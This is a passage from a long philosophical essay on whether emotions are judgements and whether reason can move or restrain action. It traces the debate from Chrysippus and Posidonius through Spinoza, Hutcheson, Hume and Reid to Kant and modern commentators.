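Grief raises another problem, which Chrysippus himself saw. As Sorabji sets out in *Posidonius: Judgements Insufficient for Emotion*, distress eases with time, although the mourner still believes that what happened was bad. Chrysippus suggested that what fades is either the judgement that it is fitting to sink or the sinking itself. Other Stoics said that the belief must be "fresh". Posidonius objected that this word explains nothing, and Cicero later tried to explain the change by saying that time allows people to reflect, so that their loss comes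 to look smaller.

That may be true over several years, but it does not explain exhaustion, the case that interested Posidonius. A widow who has wept until she is exhausted may stop grieving by midnight, though she thinks her loss as great and grief as appropriate as she did at nine o'clock. By morning the grief is back. Posidonius compares the emotional side of the soul to a horse that has bolted. When it tires, the rider regains control, though nobody has persuaded the horse of anything. Sorabji suggests that tired people may stop attending to the loss, which would explain the widow's evening without a separate emotional side of the soul. But attention is not judgement either, so this explanation does not help Chrysippus.

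Posidonius also noticed that people who accept on good evidence that some evil is approaching often feel no fear until they picture it. He concluded that argument can affect the unreasoning side of the soul only through images.

### Fear that outlasts belief

The modern form of the dispute concerns people who are afraid of what they believe to be safe. A passenger knows the accident statistics and would happily put her children on the plane, yet she grips the armrest. If fear is the judgement that something bad is coming, she should not be afraid. Sorabji concludes from such cases that the judgements Chrysippus describes are not necessary for emotion, because the impression that something bad is coming can be enough alone.

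Sorabji also thinks that brain research explains why. *What is Missing from the Judgemental Analysis?* describes the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's work in the 1990s on rats that had learned to fear a sound. The signal travels through the brain by two routes. The faster one reaches the amygdala, a small structure that sets off freezing, a change in heart rate and the release of stress hormones. The other takes about twice as long to reach the cortex, which can identify the sound and may then calm the amygdala, but sometimes fails to. A shell-shocked man can know that he has heard a door slam and still be in terror, because his experiences at the front have damaged the means of calming the amygdala. Sorabji calls these reactions the modern counterpart of Posidonius' horses.

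The research does not show whether the fast reaction should be called fear. LeDoux originally thought it should, but he now reserves "fear" for the conscious feeling and treats the quick response as a reaction to threat, which is closer to what Seneca said about trembling soldiers. The new terminology doesn't help the passenger much, because her fear is conscious and lasts for hours.

Nussbaum is the best-known modern defender of a judgement theory, chiefly in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001). According to the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, her theory derives mainly from Chrysippus and treats emotions as judgements of value about things that affect our well-being. Nussbaum answers most of the ancient objections. She says that animals and infants can make judgements because judgements need not be in words. On her account, grief fades because its content changes: the mourner once judged that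 the dead woman was central to her life, and now judges that she used to be. Someone who still feels afraid though she believes she is safe holds two conflicting judgements. She probably formed the fearful one early and built it into habits that new evidence changes only slowly.

Her answer about fear implies that the passenger contradicts herself. But someone who believed both that a shop was open and that it was shut would be badly confused, and the passenger doesn't seem confused in that way. She seems more like the person in Plato's example who sees that a stick in water looks bent but isn't fooled. Wringe (2011), in *Posidonius on Emotions and Non-Conceptual Content*, finds a theory along these lines in Posidonius. On Wringe's reading, some emotions represent the world at more than one level, and not necessarily through concepts.

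The results of therapy that treats emotions by changing beliefs partly support both Chrysippus and Posidonius. Sorabji describes a patient who was convinced that he was about to have a heart attack, although his doctors had shown that he wasn't. His therapist told him to do star jumps whenever he felt an attack coming on. No attack came, the belief weakened, and the fear weakened with it, as Chrysippus would predict. But such patients may also need to replace a vivid mental picture of themselves lying dead on the floor, and Posidonius explains this better.

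### Ovid's Medea and the weakness of true knowledge

Spinoza, in *Ethics* (1677), quotes a different Medea, the girl in Ovid's *Metamorphoses* who has just fallen in love with Jason. Her father, a king, has set Jason tasks meant to kill him, and she knows she ought not to betray her family to help him. She says, "The better path I gaze at and approve, The worse—I follow." Spinoza, who does not name her, uses the line to sum up a set of propositions on why people who know what is good so often fail to do it, a condition he calls bondage.

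Spinoza's explanation starts from the claim that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persist in its being (III.6, that is, Part III, Proposition 6). He argues that nothing contains anything that could destroy it, so destruction always comes from outside. The inference from this to striving is disputable, because a thing might fail to destroy itself without making any effort to survive. Spinoza says that this striving is the essence of the thing (III.7), and that the mind strives whether its ideas are clear or confused (III.9). He defines desire as a person's striving together with her awareness of it.

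Spinoza then reverses Chrysippus's assumption that people want things because they judge them good. He holds that they judge things good because they want them (III.9, scholium). On this view, Ovid's Medea judged Jason worth having because she had fallen in love with him.

If that is right, it is hard to see how anyone could approve the better path and follow the worse, since people should approve of whatever they want. But a person strives for different things at once, and judges each of them good. In Part IV Spinoza also defines the good more strictly, as what we certainly know to be useful to us. Medea can know in this sense that staying loyal would be better for her, and the knowledge gives her some desire to stay loyal, but another desire is stronger.

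To explain why, Spinoza uses the notion of an affect, which is a change in the body that raises or lowers its power to act, together with the idea of that change. Joy is a rise in power and sadness a fall. An affect is a passion if something outside the person is at least partly responsible for it, and active if her own nature explains it completely. Only a stronger, contrary affect can restrain or remove an affect (IV.7). It follows, with some further steps, that true knowledge of good and evil can restrain an affect only by being an affect itself, not by being true (IV.14).

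An example from the beginning of Part IV makes this easier to accept. To the naked eye, the sun seems about two hundred feet away. Someone who learns the real distance is no longer mistaken, but the sun looks just as near as before. The frightened passenger is in much the same position.

The strength of an affect depends partly on how its object appears. Other things being equal, present things move people more than future ones, and things they think certain move them more than things that may or may not happen. A desire that springs from true knowledge is especially easy to overpower when the good it aims at is distant or uncertain (IV.16–17). Jason is standing in front of Medea, while her father's grief is some way off and might never come. On Spinoza's account, Medea could master the art of measurement that Socrates recommends in the *Protagoras* and still be overcome by her passion.

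### Can understanding undo a passion?

Spinoza opens Part V by criticising the Stoics for supposing that people have absolute control over their affects. He says that experience forced them to admit how much practice such control takes, and recalls someone's comparison with training a house-dog to hunt and a hunting dog to leave hares alone. He still thinks that reason has some power over the affects, because understanding produces affects of its own.

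When the mind understands something, its power to act increases, and it feels this as joy. It also continues to strive, now guided by what it understands, so it has desires that are active rather than passive (III.58). Active affects are always forms of joy or desire and never of sadness (III.59), because sadness is a loss of power and nothing reduces its own power. Spinoza's examples are the desire to preserve oneself as reason directs and the desire to help other people and befriend them.

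He then claims that reason can lead us to every action to which a passion leads us (IV.59). His example is a man who raises his arm, clenches his fist and brings it down hard. Considered as a movement, the blow is something a human body has the power to do. Anger can bring it about, and so can a clear view of what the situation requires. R. H. M. Elwes translates Spinoza as saying that reason can do this "without emotion", but the Latin says only without that passion. Spinoza is not claiming that reason moves people without any affect, which IV.14 would hardly permit.

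Spinoza claims that a passion stops being a passion as soon as we form a clear and distinct idea of it (V.3). He argues that a passion is a confused idea, and that the idea of an idea differs from the idea itself only in how we consider it. So if someone's idea of her anger becomes clear, the anger is no longer a confused idea and therefore no longer a passion.

Jonathan Bennett, in *A Study of Spinoza's Ethics* (1984), objected that an affect is a passion because of how it came about. If an insult made a man angry, something outside him caused his anger, and nothing he learns afterwards can change that. He may come to understand his anger completely, but it will still be a passion.

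One can defend V.3 by distinguishing what starts a state from what keeps it going. If the man's anger lasts because he keeps replaying the insult, and he comes to see how the replaying works, then what he feels an hour later may owe more to his understanding than to the insult. On this reading, the original episode remains a passion and only its continuation changes. That answers Bennett's point about the past, but it gives up the plain sense of the proposition, in which the same affect stops being a passion.

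It also leaves the passenger, who may understand her fear very well and still have it. By Spinoza's own principles this should be possible, since her understanding can overcome the fear only by bringing a stronger affect, and nothing guarantees that it will. His more careful statements allow for it. In the corollary to V.3 he claims only that we control an affect better the more we know about it, and later in Part V he says that knowledge may not destroy the passions entirely but can make them the smallest part of the mind. He also recommends a kind of practice Seneca would have approved of, such as going over common insults in advance and thinking about how best to meet them, so that the answer comes to mind when it's needed.

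Another of Spinoza's remedies relies less on the disputed proof. He observes that sadness over a loss lessens once a person sees that she could not have prevented it (V.6). Nobody pities a baby for being unable to talk, for example, because everyone regards this as natural and necessary. The observation is true of many regrets but much less true of grief, since the bereaved may be certain that nothing could have been done and still grieve.

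### Between Hume and the rationalists

Spinoza anticipates much of what Hume would say. He holds that knowledge of the truth does not restrain a passion merely by being true, that only a contrary affect can oppose an affect, and that people call things good because they want them. A reader who stopped at IV.17 of the *Ethics* might mistake him for a Humean.

Like the rationalists, Spinoza holds that understanding gives people new desires as well as showing them how to satisfy old ones. A man who comes to understand himself and his neighbours will want their friendship for reasons that had not moved him before. Spinoza thinks that reason leads people to want understanding itself most of all (IV.26), and that they arrive at this final goal by thinking.

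A Humean can answer that all of this rests on the striving to persist, which no one reasons their way into. On this view, reasoning has merely shown the man that friendship and understanding serve something he was after from the start. Spinoza would agree that the striving comes first, but he would say that it is what a mind is and that reasoning is one of its forms, so it is not a desire from outside reason. Hume's followers can at least imagine a being that has perfect understanding but no desires and so never acts, whereas Spinoza would consider such a being a contradiction in terms.

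## Hume's scratched finger and reason as servant of the passions

David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion in determining what someone does. By "passion" he meant any emotion or desire, however mild. Moralists since Plato had told people to side with their reason against their passions, but if Hume was right, the two never conflict.

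### Hutcheson and the man who loves luxury

Francis Hutcheson, who later taught moral philosophy at Glasgow, had already made much of Hume's case in *Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, published in 1728 with *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections*. He was arguing against rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, who thought that right actions are those that agree with reason, and that we perceive this agreement much as we perceive mathematical truths. Hutcheson defined reason as "our Power of finding out true Propositions" and asked how an action could agree with that. He argued that there are as many truths about robbery as about respect for property, so an action can't be right merely because truths apply to it.

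Hutcheson distinguishes two kinds of reason for an action. An exciting reason is a truth that explains what moved the person, as when a man who loves luxury pursues wealth because it buys pleasures. A justifying reason is a truth that explains why anyone should approve of the action, such as the fact that someone who risks his life in a just war helps to save his countrymen. Hutcheson argues that exciting reasons depend on desires, and justifying reasons on a moral sense, a capacity to feel approval of kindness as directly as the tongue tastes sweetness.

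To show that exciting reasons depend on desires, Hutcheson keeps asking why. A man wants wealth because it brings pleasure, but if we ask why he wants pleasure, he has no further truth to offer. He could say that an instinct makes him want it, but then the instinct moves him, not the statement about it, just as rhubarb strengthens the stomach and propositions about rhubarb don't. The truth that a hundred happy people are more than one will not move a man who cares for nobody else, any more than learning that a hundred stones are more than one will make someone with no love of heaps start piling them up.

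This argument proves that a chain of means has to end in a final goal. A rationalist can accept that and still hold that a truth might move him in another way, if seeing that other people's happiness was worth wanting made him want it. Hutcheson replies by asking what "worth wanting" could mean, if not that somebody wants or approves of the thing. That is a good question, but the rationalist may be able to answer it.

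### Why reasoning starts nothing

Hume takes the kinds of reasoning one at a time:

1. All reasoning is either demonstration, which traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or reasoning from experience about what causes what.
2. Demonstration concerns ideas only, whereas anyone who acts is trying to affect real things. It therefore influences action only by helping us to reason about causes.
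3. The prospect of pleasure or pain from a thing makes us want it or want to avoid it, and this feeling spreads to whatever we find to be connected with the thing as cause or effect.
4. Reasoning about causes finds the connections. It steers the feeling but does not produce it, because learning that one thing causes another moves nobody who is indifferent to both.
5. So reasoning alone never moves anyone to act.

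Hume's example for step 2 is a merchant who adds up his accounts with someone to learn what single sum will have the same effect, in paying his debts and going to market, as all the separate items together. If he had no debts and wanted nothing from the market, the total would not move him to act.

Hume's readers disagree about step 3. Traditionally they took him to mean that beliefs, as products of reasoning, move nobody without a separate desire, which is why the modern Humean theory of motivation is named after him. But the prospect of pleasure looks very much like a belief that something will be pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* points out that Hume seems to state plainly, in an earlier section of the *Treatise*, that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause passions. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Hume on Motivation and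 Virtue*, a review of a collection of essays, Charles Pigden and Constantine Sandis conclude from such passages that he cannot have thought all beliefs inert. Other scholars take "reason" here to mean only the activity of comparing ideas, which allows a belief to move people once they have it. If either reading is right, Hume did not hold the Humean theory.

In *David Hume*, Qu and Radcliffe set out the reply, which Elizabeth Radcliffe has defended at length, that for Hume beliefs influence people only in the presence of passions. Hume lists a "general appetite to good" among human desires, and by "good" he usually means pleasure, so he can point to a standing desire. But this appetite may be no more than a tendency to want things once one believes them pleasant, and Radcliffe's opponents could describe that tendency as the belief's power to produce desire.

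Hume could not have proved that no belief ever moves anyone by itself. He held that we learn what causes what only from experience, so his argument has to appeal to what we observe. His later work adds little. The *Dissertation on the Passions* (1757) drops the argument. *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) asserts briefly that truths which "beget no desire or aversion" cannot influence conduct, which leaves open the possibility that other truths do beget them.

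### Why it stops nothing either

From the claim that reason alone cannot produce an action, Hume infers that it cannot prevent one:

1. Only an impulse in the contrary direction can oppose the impulse of a passion.
2. If reason supplied such an impulse, that impulse would produce an action whenever nothing opposed it.
3. Reason alone never produces an action.
4. So reason cannot oppose a passion.

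Spinoza had already held that only a contrary affect can restrain an affect. Hume admitted that his own conclusion might seem extraordinary: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." According to a review of Radcliffe's *Hume, Passion, and Action* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, even Clarke agreed that reason needs the help of some inclination to move anyone. Hume was more original in arguing that reason needs the same help to control a passion.

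Step 2 assumes that whatever can stop a movement could also start one. A car's brakes are a counterexample, since they can stop the car but cannot start it. Similarly, a person might have a power to veto her wishes that never produced a wish. To rule out such a veto, Hume also needs his argument that reason could never find anything in a passion to object to.

### The finger and the fruit

This argument is about truth, and pushes and pulls do not come into it:

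1. To conflict with truth or reason, a state of mind must represent something and get it wrong, as an idea does when it fails to match the object it copies.
2. A passion is not a copy of anything. Hume calls it "an original existence" and says that his anger refers to other things no more than his being "thirsty, or sick, or more than five foot high".
3. So no passion can conflict with truth or reason.

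Hume allows that a passion can loosely be called unreasonable in two cases. Someone may fear or hope for a thing that does not exist, as when a child fears a wolf under the bed. Or she may be wrong about causes and so choose means that will not achieve her end. Strictly speaking, he says, the false judgement is unreasonable in these cases, not the passion.

A man therefore does not go against reason if he prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Suppose he knows how much a scratch hurts, what the end of the world would involve, and that refusing the scratch will bring about the end of the world. He believes nothing false, and if he wants only to avoid the scratch, he has not chosen the wrong means either, so there is no error for reason to correct. If he wanted to keep his finger unharmed, he would have chosen the wrong means, because the finger will be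 destroyed with everything else.

Hume also says it is not contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, so he isn't defending selfishness. He says the same of preferring what one admits to be one's lesser good. Socrates, in the *Protagoras*, called this a mistake in measuring. Hume thinks it need not involve any mistake, because a trivial good can, in some circumstances, produce the stronger desire, just as a one-pound weight in the right position can lift a hundred pounds.

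On Hume's view, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is no less wicked. *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book 3 of the *Treatise*, holds that actions can be laudable or blameable but never reasonable or unreasonable.

Reasoning can still end many of a person's desires. Hume may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and his longing stops when somebody convinces him that it isn't. Any wish that depended on the longing stops too, such as the wish to borrow a ladder to pick the fruit. But on Hume's account, reasoning cannot change the liking for sweet things that made the fruit attractive.

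Hume says that passions give way "without any opposition" once we discover that they rest on a false belief, but this is often untrue. A passenger can believe that her flight is safe and still grip the armrest in fear. Hume could answer that she has no false belief for her fear to rest on. But then her fear would not be unreasonable even in the loose sense, though she herself would call it unreasonable.

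### What pride is about

Hume's claim that a passion refers to nothing sounds false, since people are afraid *of* things, and his own account of pride makes it look even less plausible. Qu and Radcliffe illustrate the account with a woman who owns a lovely painting. The painting gives her pleasure and, because it is hers, brings the idea of herself to mind. Pride is also pleasant and directs her thoughts to herself, so her mind passes easily from the pleasure to the pride. For Hume, pride never comes without an idea of the self.

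Hume can still hold that the feeling is simple and that these ideas accompany it without being part of it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Radcliffe rejects the charge that Hume overlooked or denied that emotions are about things. Hume used "represent" to mean "copy", and denied only that a passion is a copy.

Read this way, the argument is easier to defend but proves less. It comes close to the modern point about direction of fit, which seems right about desires, since Ruth's wish for cleaner air is not false when the air is dirty. The argument is less convincing about pride. If the painting turns out to belong to the woman's sister, her pride itself seems mistaken, but Hume has to say that only the belief that came with it was.

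### What Hume counts as reason

If reason does more than tell the true from the false, a desire could conflict with it without being false. Hume says that reason only tells the true from the false: "Reason is the discovery of truth or falshood." Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, who both owe a good deal to Kant, are among the critics who find this too narrow. As Qu and Radcliffe describe the objection, reason might also recognise necessary truths that move whoever grasps them. If so, Hume's argument about truth reaches its conclusion only because of how he defines reason.

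That is a fair charge against the argument about truth, but not against Hume's whole case. The example of the merchant and his accounts is meant to show how people respond when they learn something, which no definition can settle. Hutcheson had already used the same definition of reason, so Hume did not invent it to suit himself, and the rationalists they both attacked had invited it by comparing moral knowledge to mathematics. Hume also challenged the rationalists to say what else reason did. He said that if they claimed it perceived a moral relation missing from his list, he could not reply until someone told him what the relation was.

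Scholars also disagree about whether Hume thought that reason requires people even to take the means to their ends. Suppose a woman wants to keep a bad tooth and knows that only a dentist can save it, but never rings one. Many modern Humeans would call her irrational. She is not unreasonable in either of Hume's two loose senses, because her beliefs about the tooth and the dentist are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instrumentalists think Hume's view is that reason requires her to ring, while sceptics think his view is that reason makes no demands on action at all. Hume never discusses such a case, but he does say that no action can be contrary to reason, and that preferring one's acknowledged lesser good is not contrary to it. Both remarks favour the sceptics, at least as readers of the *Treatise*.

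The view now called Humean is easier to find in Hutcheson than in Hume. Hutcheson wrote that a person acts reasonably if he forms true opinions of what his actions will lead to and then chooses whatever best serves his instincts. Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson's Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, similarly interprets Hutcheson's exciting reasons as facts that would move a person who reasoned without error, so anyone who knows them and stays unmoved has made a mistake. To criticise the woman with the tooth, a Humean has to side with Hutcheson and accept that being reasonable requires more of her than true beliefs.

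### Calm passions and Reid's complaint

If reason never conflicts with passion, Hume has to explain why nearly everybody thinks it does. He says that people classify what goes on in their minds by how it feels, and reasoning produces hardly any feeling. Some desires also produce little feeling, including benevolence, love of life, kindness to children and the general appetite to good. He calls these calm passions and thinks that people mistake them for reason. Violent passions are those people cannot help noticing, such as rage at an insult or terror at immediate danger. Resentment appears in both groups, because the same passion can be calm at one time and violent at another.

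A calm passion need not be weak. When Plato's thirsty man refuses a drink that would harm him, Hume would say that a calm concern for his own good has overcome a violent thirst. Hume calls it strength of mind when a person's calm passions usually prevail over the violent ones, though he adds that nobody has it all the time. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Radcliffe thinks Hume also allows for deliberate self-control, because a person can imagine a future pleasure or pain and so rouse one passion to help her control another.

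Plato counted the thirsty man's concern for his own good as part of reason, whereas Hume thinks it is a calm passion that only resembles reason. If calm passions and reason feel alike, the feeling is no better evidence for Hume than for Plato. Hume relies instead on his earlier argument that reasoning produces no motives, and he uses the calm passions to explain why, in his view, people mistakenly think it does.

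Thomas Reid, a fellow Scot and one of Hume's sharpest critics, suspected that the dispute was largely about a word. In *The Principles of Action* (1788), he complains that Hume calls everything that moves people a "passion". In ordinary speech a passion is a passing agitation, like a storm at sea, that distorts a man's judgement, and nobody thinks that reason ought to serve passions of that kind. Reid separates animal motives, which people share with beasts, from rational ones. A mouse that bites because it cannot run away shows animal resentment. Deliberate resentment requires the belief that someone has wronged you, and therefore an idea of justice, which a mouse does not have.

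Reid retells Locke's story of a gentleman who was cured of madness by a very painful operation. The gentleman was deeply grateful to the man who performed it, and said so, but could never bear the sight of him afterwards.

Reid is right that Hume's slogan shocks people mainly because of how they use the word "passion". But Hume could accept everything Reid says about the gentleman who was grateful for being cured of madness. His gratitude depended on his judgement that the operation had done him good, and Hume allows that judgements can call up passions. Hume would add that a man who did not care whether he was mad or sane would have felt no gratitude for the cure. Reid shows that only creatures who can judge have certain motives, but not that judgement alone produces them.

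### From motives to morals

Hume uses what he has said about motives to argue that morality does not come from reason. As he puts it in Book 3:

1. Morality influences people's passions and actions.
2. Reason alone can have no such influence.
3. So morality does not come from reason.

Hume supports step 1 by observing that people take great trouble to teach morality, which would be pointless if it had no effect, and that their sense of duty often governs what they do.

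Hume's conclusion does not follow as easily as he thinks. Weather forecasts come from reasoning, yet they influence what people do, because people want to stay dry. To rule out a similar account of moral judgements, Hume needs them to move people without any further passion. That claim is controversial, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he offers no support for it. Qu and Radcliffe take him to mean that people typically feel some effect when they recognise a duty, even if it is too weak to make them act. That is believable, but it is true of forecasts too. On another reading, he is showing only that comparing ideas is a different activity from telling right from wrong. This avoids the problem but makes his argument a much weaker challenge to rationalism.

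Hume also attacks the moral rationalists more directly. He argues that reasoning about what to do can go wrong in only two ways. A man may wrongly think a fruit delicious, or he may choose a bad way of reaching it. Hume considers both errors innocent and concludes that wickedness cannot consist in either. William Wollaston had suggested that wrong actions are wrong because they in effect declare something false. Hume replied that a passer-by who saw him through a window with his neighbour's wife might think she was Hume's own. On Wollaston's theory, Hume would have done nothing wrong if he had shut the window, because nobody would have been misled.

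Hume argues instead that people tell right from wrong by feeling. If we examine a wilful murder from every side, he says, we find motives, thoughts and passions, but we find the vice only when we look into ourselves and notice that we disapprove. Many readers conclude that he thinks moral judgements are not beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy urges caution, because Hume did not think that all beliefs come from reason. He thought some come directly from the senses, for example.

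Clarke and his allies held that the measures of right and wrong bind every rational being, God included. Hume answered, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." He said that to establish their claim, they would have to prove that knowledge of right and wrong must influence every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differed in other ways. He thought nobody could prove this, because we learn only from experience what moves a mind, and experience never shows that anything must happen. Kant agreed that experience could not supply the proof and looked for it elsewhere.

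## Kant's man before the gallows and action from duty

Hume had said that nobody could prove that knowledge of right and wrong must move every mind. Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), argued that it can move every rational one, and illustrated this with a story in two parts. In the first part, a man says that he cannot resist his lust when the chance to satisfy it comes. Suppose a gallows stood in front of the house where he has this chance, and he would be hanged on it as soon as he had satisfied his lust. Kant thinks it obvious that the man would then find he could control himself.

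Now suppose that the same man's ruler threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honourable man whom the ruler wants to destroy. He may not dare to say that he would overcome his love of life and refuse, but Kant thinks he must admit that he could. He judges that he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to. In this way, Kant says, he learns that he is free, which he would otherwise never have known.

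Hume could accept the first half of the story, in which fear of death overcomes the man's lust and disproves only his claim that it was irresistible. Pauline Kleingeld (2010), in *Moral consciousness and the 'fact of reason'*, points out that the man doesn't learn of his freedom in this half, whether or not he holds back. In the second half, love of life inclines him to lie, and Kant opposes it only with the thought that lying would be wrong.

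A Humean can easily think of other motives for refusing. The man may pity the victim, hate his ruler, or dread what his neighbours will say. Kant could reply that the man would admit, without first checking whether he had any of these feelings, that he could refuse. That is probably true, but it only shows what he believes about himself. A sentry may also believe that he can stay awake because he ought to, and then fall asleep. Kant can answer that duty governs only what a person wills, so a sentry who did everything in his power to stay awake has done his duty. But Hume disputed whether the thought of duty can govern what a person wills.

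### The fact of reason

Kant says that the story confirms an argument he has already given. He calls the rule on which a person acts a maxim, such as "I will lie when my life depends on it." The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A will that could follow a law simply because it had the form of a law would not depend on natural causes, so it would be free.
2. A free will would not depend on any object of desire, so it would have only the form of law to guide it.
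3. So a will is free if and only if an unconditional law can guide it.
4. We are not directly aware of being free, and experience shows us only causes and effects.
5. We are directly aware of the unconditional law whenever we consider what maxim to adopt.
6. So we learn from the law that we are free.

Kant calls the awareness in step 5 a "fact of reason", because we cannot deduce it from anything we knew before and do not get it from the senses. Many readers think he simply asserted what he needed to prove. Kleingeld quotes Paul Guyer's description of the move as "footstamping" and Allen Wood's as "moralistic bluster".

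Her own defence starts with the word *Factum*, which in Kant's day could mean either a fact or a deed. She takes it to mean a fact that reason has produced. This explains why Kant thought that reason had not merely discovered the fact, but it doesn't show that reason, rather than a strict upbringing, produced our awareness of the moral law. To show that, she describes how people deliberate. People who think seriously about what to do ask whether their ends are worth pursuing, as well as how to achieve them. If they go on long enough, they ask whether to act on their inclinations at all, and this question presupposes a standard that does not come from their inclinations.

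A Humean will doubt the last step. A woman can question her ambition because she loves her family, and question her devotion to her family because she wants a life of her own. She could examine every desire she has in this way, appealing only to other desires. Kleingeld's argument requires her to question all of them at once, which few people seem to do.

Kleingeld also answers the charge that the man's freedom may be an illusion. On her reading, Kant claims only that the man must judge that he is free when he is deciding what to do. Kant thought nobody could prove this judgement true from outside, but that nobody could prove it false either. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, illustrates the point with a woman who knows that a device in her brain will determine everything she thinks today. She decides to work, suspects that the device caused this decision, and rebelliously goes shopping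 instead, though the device may have caused that too. Knowing about the device doesn't help her choose, so she has to decide as if she were free. That seems right, but a Humean also has to decide what to do, and may do so based entirely on what he wants.

### Two kinds of imperative

A hypothetical imperative requires an action as a means to some end. In Korsgaard's example, someone who wills to be healthy ought to exercise. If he gives up that end and has no other that requires exercise, the imperative no longer applies to him. A categorical imperative applies whatever a person wants.

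Kant found hypothetical imperatives easy to explain. To will an end is to set oneself to bring it about, which includes setting oneself to take the means. Merely wanting an end does not include this, since a man can want for thirty years to be fit and never try to become so.

Kant thought the content of the categorical imperative follows from its being categorical. Korsgaard reconstructs the argument with an example. If the reason we ought to make only promises we intend to keep were that God commands it, the rule would bind only people who have to obey God. A rule that binds everyone cannot depend on a further law, such as one that we must obey God. Without such conditions, only the form of a law is left, which is that it holds for everybody. Kant concludes that we must act only on maxims that we could at the same time will as universal laws.

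In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he applies this to a man who needs money. The man knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. The test goes like this:

1. He states his maxim: when I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay, though I know I never will.
2. He imagines a world in which everyone who needs money does this as a matter of course.
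3. He asks whether he could carry out his plan in that world. He couldn't, because lenders would laugh at such promises.
4. So he cannot will his maxim and at the same time will that it be a universal law, and he must not act on it.

The man's plan works only because most people don't do the same. Kant is not predicting that others will copy him, or arguing that the results would be bad if they did. Other maxims fail for a different reason. A world in which nobody helps anybody is possible, but Kant thinks no one could will it, because everyone will need help at some point.

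### Is the law empty?

In the *Philosophy of Right* (1820), G. W. F. Hegel objected that Kant's test has no content of its own. A world without property is not contradictory, so theft contradicts something only if we have already decided that there should be property. The same goes for promises. If Hegel is right, pure reason does not require people to do anything, so there is little reason to ask whether it could move them.

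Korsgaard concedes part of this. She says it is nearly a tautology that false promises are wrong, because anyone who knows what promises are knows that one must not make them without intending to keep them. For her the real moral question is why a person should not use such conventions to manipulate others. She has also suggested the best reply to Hegel, that the contradiction lies in the man's will and not in the imagined world. He relies on promises to get the money while willing a law under which promises would not get it.

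This works well against cheats, but less well against violence, which can succeed without a convention. It also seems to condemn harmless plans. A woman who shops on Tuesday mornings to avoid the queues would fail if everyone did the same. Kantians answer that her real maxim is to shop when it is quiet, which everyone could adopt. They are probably right about her, but the cheat can also redescribe his action, so the test depends on somebody deciding which description is honest.

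### The philanthropist

The *Groundwork* also contains a better case than the gallows for testing Hume, because someone in it acts. Kant first describes people who are so sympathetic that they enjoy making others happy. He says their actions are right and deserve praise but have no true moral worth. He then imagines a philanthropist who can still help others but whose own grief has extinguished all his sympathy for them. If this man tears himself out of his "deadly insensibility" and helps them simply because it is his duty, his action has moral worth for the first time.

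Kant distinguishes between acting in accordance with duty, which any inclination may lead a person to do, and acting from duty. He distrusts sympathy because it leads people to do right only by luck. Barbara Herman gives the example of a kind person who, late at night, helps someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum, and so may be helping a thief.

The philanthropist is a counterexample to Hume only if he has no relevant desire, and Kant simply stipulates that he has none. Hume would say that a calm passion moved him, perhaps a settled kindness that he no longer feels. Kant could not rule this out by observation. He admitted in the same book that we can never be certain that anyone has acted purely from duty, because hidden self-love may always have been the cause.

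Friedrich Schiller mocked the idea in a pair of couplets of 1796. A man who enjoys helping his friends worries that he is therefore not virtuous. He is told to try to despise them, and then to do with aversion what duty commands.

The joke is unfair, because Kant removes the philanthropist's sympathy to make his motive visible, not to improve him. Kant called it "a very beautiful thing" to do good out of love. Schiller had made the same complaint seriously in a 1793 essay, and Kant replied that a cheerful heart in doing one's duty is a sign of genuine virtue. But Kant also wrote that it is dangerous to let other motives even cooperate with the moral law, which is hard to reconcile with his kinder remarks.

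Michael Stocker later gave the objection a better form. Suppose a friend visits you in hospital, and you learn that he came only because he thinks it his duty. You would be disappointed, and rightly. Herman's answer is that duty need not be the visitor's immediate motive. He can come because he likes you, provided that he would not have come if it had been wrong. This is a sensible view of friendship, but it also means that on most days inclination moves us to act and duty only keeps us from acting wrongly, so our conduct on those days is no evidence against Hume.

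### Respect

Kant thought that when reason moves people, it also produces a feeling in them, which he called respect. The moral law only limits people's fondness for themselves, but awareness of it destroys their conceit, the tendency to think that they are worth a great deal however they behave. A gambler who has lost may be annoyed at his own folly, but one who has won by cheating must despise himself, even though he is richer.

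This humiliation is painful, but it also weakens the inclinations that stood in the way of duty, and Kant counts removing an obstacle as equivalent to a positive push. Respect is the same feeling considered in relation to the law. Kant says that when he meets a plain, humble man who is more upright than he is, his mind bows whether he likes it or not, however high he holds his head. People are so reluctant to feel this respect that they look for faults in the other person to make it easier to bear.

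Scholars disagree about whether the feeling of respect or the recognition of the law moves us to act. Richard McCarty holds that respect moves people through its strength, as other feelings do, and Kant does call it "the only and the undoubted moral motive". Andrews Reath thinks that recognising the law moves a person and that the feeling is an effect of this. Kant also supports Reath's view when he says that if a feeling had to come first to give the law its influence, the action would conform to the law without being moral. He also writes that respect is not a motive to morality but "morality itself subjectively considered as a motive". This suggests that the recognition and the feeling are one event, which we can describe either as a thought or as something that happens to a creature with inclinations. Korsgaard, who generally sides with Kant, finds it unclear exactly how the feeling is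 meant to work as an incentive. Kant said that human reason cannot explain how a law can directly determine the will, and that this is the same problem as how a free will is possible.

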